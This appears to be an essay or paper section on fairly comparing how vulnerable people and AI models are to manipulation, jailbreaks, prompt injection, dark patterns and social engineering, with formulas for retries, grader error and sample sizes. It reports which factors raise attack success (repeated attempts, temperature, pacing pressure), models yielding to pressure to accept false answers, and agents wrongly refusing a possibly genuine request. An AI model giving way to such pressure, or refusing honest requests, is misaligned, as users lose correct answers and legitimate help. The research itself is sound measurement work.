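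A plain request repeated as many times as the jailbreak makes a good control. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random. At least one reply passed their grader for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a different grader, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model.

Feedback is harder to match because an attacker can read an open model's probability of agreeing even when it refuses, which is impossible with a person. In a fair test, the attacker would see only the target's words. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that equal numbers of responses don't mean equal effort, since some attacks call other models to revise their prompts. For human attackers, the equivalent of those extra calls would be hours of work.

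Researchers can measure prior search only if they log it from the start. Cuvin and colleagues give an unusually full account of theirs: they produced 1,990 candidate tasks, kept 600 after human checks, and stopped after one round to avoid fitting the dark patterns to the agent used to test them. But the designs came from real websites that had already used them on people. This should favour the agents, because people were in effect the surrogate targets. People have also had years to learn these tricks, though, and one participant told Guo and colleagues about now instinctively closing anything that pops up. A record of prior search should therefore cover what the target has already encountered as well as what the attacker has tried.

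A person and a model shown the same number of words don't necessarily get the same exposure time. A many-shot prompt of 70,000 tokens is roughly 50,000 words, which would take a person more than three hours to read. Time to think also matters. When Cuvin and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to 256 tokens of reasoning, dark patterns worked on it less than 40% of the time, not far above the rate for people. With 16,384 tokens, they worked 71.2% of the time. However, with the short limit the agent completed only 16.4% of its tasks, so it may have avoided some dark patterns by getting stuck before they could affect it.

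The target's knowledge of who is speaking depends partly on how the message arrives. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a test in which the attacker can only send an agent messages from outside, and can't change the agent's instructions or plant text in the output of its tools. The attacker is much like a stranger writing to an employee, and can't fabricate turns in the conversation.

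Another problem is that models and people may suspect a trick. In a case described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received an email asking for help and dismissed it as an attack. One replied, "If this is a test of whether I'll fall for social engineering: I won't." In the study by Guo and colleagues, four of the 29 people suspected that the researchers had planted the dark patterns. Researchers can look for suspicion in a model's reasoning and ask people about it afterwards, but they shouldn't drop suspicious targets from the main result. These targets often resisted because they saw through the trick, so dropping them would make the group look less resistant than it is.

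People can also give up, as they often do when a website annoys them, so Tang and colleagues told some of their agents that they could stop if they felt stuck or didn't want to continue. In Guo and colleagues' study, by contrast, one agent kept asking for permission, and an automatic program answered yes. A cautious agent that checks with its user before accepting an offer might therefore have counted as one that fell for it.

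It may be impossible to make people and models lose equally by giving in, because a person who sends money to a fraudster becomes poorer and a model doesn't. A partial solution is to make the loss fall on someone else. For example, both could look after a small sum meant for a charity while the attacker tries to redirect it. Researchers could then vary the sum and see whether people and models become more careful as it grows.

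Even if all six conditions match, a grader can create a difference that isn't there. Let r be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The recorded rate is then

s · r + f · (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems. The grader is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes, so it records a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. The problem is worse when success is rare. If 2% of people really give way, a grader that detects 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes will record 4.7%. People's replies differ from models' replies, so researchers should check the grader against human judgements for each group separately.

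### How much of a gap is due to retries

Let M(k) be an attack's success rate against a model within k attempts, and H(1) the rate for people on a first attempt. An unmatched comparison sets M(K), for some large number of attempts K, against H(1). The gap between them has two parts:

M(K) − H(1) = (M(K) − M(1)) + (M(1) − H(1))

The first part is what retries add against the model, and the second is the difference on a first attempt. The share of the gap due to retries is therefore

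(M(K) − M(1)) / (M(K) − H(1))

The values M(1) = 4.7% and M(100) = 63.0% come from the prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.5. Human rates have not been measured for the same scenarios, so the ones in this table are assumptions. The last row is for an attack that succeeds 65% of the time on the first attempt and always succeeds eventually. That 65% is about the lowest success rate for persona prompts in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

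| Model, first attempt | Model, all attempts | People, first attempt | First-attempt difference | Share due to retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) | 2% | 2.7 points | 96% |
| 4.7% | 33.6% (10 attempts) | 2% | 2.7 points | 91% |
| 4.7% | 63.0% (100 attempts) | 10% | −5.3 points | 110% |
| 65% | 100% | 2% | 63 points | 36% |

If 2% of people would give way, retries account for 58.3 of the 61 points. If 10% would, the model gives way less often than people on a first attempt, and the share due to retries exceeds 100% because they also have to offset that first-attempt difference. A human rate of 10% is plausible for a message that deceives people about who sent it, but nobody has measured the rate, and the conclusion could change completely depending on what it is.

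For the attack that succeeds on the first attempt 65% of the time, retries can add at most 35 points. Even if the attack always succeeded eventually, retries would explain only about a third of the gap. If its success rate levelled off at 75%, they would explain 14%.

Even when retries explain a large share of the gap, the model can be much less steady than a person. In the first row, retries explain 96% of the gap, yet the model gives way on a first attempt more than twice as often as people do. The share also grows with K, even if the model stays the same. It can also depend on temperature, a setting that people don't have. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled small Llama 2 models 49 times per request, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most temperatures, but the chance of at least one success rose with the temperature. It is best to report the first-attempt difference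 next to the share, together with K and the settings.

The calculation also credits retries with everything that persistence achieves, whereas the reset explanation is about forgetting. People with intact memories can give way to persistence too, as the hospital staff in the eight-month phishing study did. Let H(K) be the rate for people who face K attempts and remember them. What the model's lack of memory adds is then at most about

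(M(K) − M(1)) − (H(K) − H(1))

If people went from 2% to 20% over a hundred attempts, persistence alone would account for 18 of the 58.3 points. That would leave 40.3 points for forgetting and any other reason persistence works better on models.

### Scripts that each target meets once

Researchers could measure the first-attempt difference by developing scripts on one pool of targets and using them once on another. They would refine half of the scripts on people and half on models, with the same number of trials and only the replies as feedback. They would then stop changing the wording and send every script to new people and new models. Each target could promise to keep a secret, such as a stranger's private answer to a survey question, and the script would try to get the target to reveal it. Breaking that promise would be a failure of values, but probably one mild enough for an ethics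 board to accept.

Each target sees only one script, so memory of earlier attempts can't protect anyone. Prior search is equal, and testing both sets of scripts on both groups shows how much the results depend on whom the attacker practised on. If each set worked much better on the group it was refined on, any study that used only one set would be misleading. The low agreement that Chen, Chen and Li found suggests this could well happen.

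The main difficulty is finding new models, because a fresh copy of the same model is not a new target in the way that another person is. The researchers could reserve models from other developers for testing, but only a limited number exist, and they may have learned from similar text. The result would therefore apply to people in general, within the limits of the sample, but only to the particular models tested.

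The number of targets needed depends on the two rates. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the rates are 4.7% for the model and 2% for people, detecting the difference takes a sample of about 690 in each group. If the rate for people is 10% instead, about 380 in each group is enough. If an attack worked on 65% of model runs and 2% of people, a handful of each would be enough. Showing that two rates are practically the same takes a larger sample. Ruling out a difference of more than 2 percentage points when both rates are really 3% would take about 1,250 in each group.

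These figures assume that every result is independent, which isn't true when many people receive the same script. If each script goes to m people, and the results of two people with the same script have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With 35 people per script and ρ at 0.05, the correction factor is 2.7, so the study would need about 1,900 people and 54 scripts. At $15 an hour, the rate Cuvin and colleagues paid, ten-minute sessions for everyone would cost less than $5,000. The problem is much worse for models, because rerunning a script on the same model often gives the same result. Writing about 690 different scripts, and sending each to one person and once to each model, would remove the need for the correction for both people and models.

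### A model that remembers the attacker

Researchers can also test the role of memory directly, without involving people. They would run the same sequence of attacks on the same model twice, once with the model starting afresh on each attempt and once with it given a record of every earlier attempt by the same attacker. The difference between the two curves at K attempts is the effect of forgetting.

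The reset explanation predicts that the success rate will rise much less over repeated attempts if the model remembers its earlier failures. For example, if each remembered failure halved the chance that the next attempt succeeds, the cumulative success rate for Opus 4.5 would start at 4.7% and level off at about 9%, instead of reaching 63.0% after a hundred attempts. If the curves with and without memory stayed close together, that would be strong evidence against the explanation, at least for that attack.

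*Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) used a method that isolates the effect of conversation history. The researchers asked models factual questions that the models could answer correctly, then pressed them to accept a false answer. When a model accepted it, the researchers saved the conversation and continued it separately under different histories. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, then gave the right answer in 16 of 46 cases with the whole conversation in its context, and in 42 of 46 when a neutral exchange replaced it.

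For that model, keeping the conversation in context reduced accuracy. The pressure and the model's giving in to it don't fully explain this, because when the researchers removed both and kept only the original question and the model's correct first answer, it was still right in only 23 of the 46 cases. The result doesn't hold generally. In 87 cases across six other, mostly larger models, the answer was right 79 times with the conversation kept and 75 times in a fresh one. These were questions of fact, and a model might respond differently to a record of an attack on its values. Still, a memory test should separate records of refusals from records of successful attacks, since refusals may help a model resist and successful attacks may encourage it to give in.

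A record of past attacks could also make a model refuse everything. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* never seriously considered that the email they rejected might be genuine. The experiment would therefore need to include honest requests and count how many the model wrongly refuses. It would also need a condition with an equally long but irrelevant record, because long contexts can change a model's behaviour whatever they contain. A full transcript is also a much better memory than any person has, so a short summary, or a record with parts missing, would make a fairer comparison.

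### Different people in place of resets

Researchers can't reset a person between attempts, so they can try a new person each time, as some fraudsters do. They would form many groups of K people, make one attempt on each person, and compare M(K) with the share of groups in which at least one attempt succeeded.

The trouble is that people differ from one another. If p̄ is the average chance of giving way, the chance that at least one of K randomly chosen people does so is

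1 − (1 − p̄)^K

If one person faces K attempts and their memory is reset after each, the chance that at least one succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over people. This can't be higher than the chance for K different people, and is usually lower. If half of all people had a 4% chance of giving way to each message and the other half never would, the average chance per message would be 2%. At least one of a hundred attempts would then succeed 87% of the time if each were made on a different person, but only 49% of the time if all were made on one person with memory resets. The model's 63.0% lies between these, so the same people would look more fragile than the model under the first calculation and steadier under the second.

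The researchers could correct for this if they knew how much people differ in how easily they give in. One way to find out is to try each person twice, several weeks apart, with different stories. If the people who gave in the first time are much more likely than the others to give in the second time, a few gullible people account for most of the successes, and the figure for different people is a serious overestimate. People will remember some of the first attempt, but the phishing results suggest that changing the story removes much of the effect of that memory.

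Scenarios differ for models too, so the test should give people and models the same scenarios and analyse each scenario separately. Otherwise, someone could seem gullible only because they were given a scenario that sways most people.

### Equal conversation time and a later check

Tests with a single message miss gradual change. To measure it, researchers could have people and models talk to the same partner, who follows the same plan each time, for the same number of turns and roughly the same number of words. They would test them before the conversation, immediately after it, and again later, each time measuring their willingness to do something they normally wouldn't.

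The plan has to fix when each kind of pressure is applied, as well as the total amount. Dutta and colleagues gave one small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, the same kinds of pressure either one at a time or all together near the end, with the same number of chances to respond. It accepted the false answer 27.3 percentage points more often when the pressure came one turn at a time. A conversation partner who improvises would vary the timing without anyone noticing.

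The later check distinguishes lasting changes from temporary ones. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, most of the AI models' effect on people's political views had worn off months later. A model always recovers in a new session, because the conversation never changed its weights. It may not recover within the same session, which researchers can test by adding unrelated turns before they ask again. They should run each check on a separate copy of the saved conversation, so that one question can't influence the next.

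How researchers score recovery also matters. Dutta and colleagues studied 126 cases in which a model had accepted a false answer and was asked again with the whole conversation still in context. The models gave the right answer in 68 cases and repeated the false one in 20. In most of the rest, they hedged or declined to answer. If the test had recorded only right answers, the false belief would have appeared to persist in all 58 cases without one.

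The biggest weakness of the design is that there is no natural way to convert a model's turns into a person's days. Kwok and colleagues found that the effects of intimate conversation on models had partly faded after four shallow turns, but nobody can say whether that is faster or slower than a person who has recovered by the following week. The person has also slept, read other things and perhaps asked a friend whether the conversation seemed odd. Letting some people discuss the conversation and asking others not to would show how much of human recovery depends on other people.
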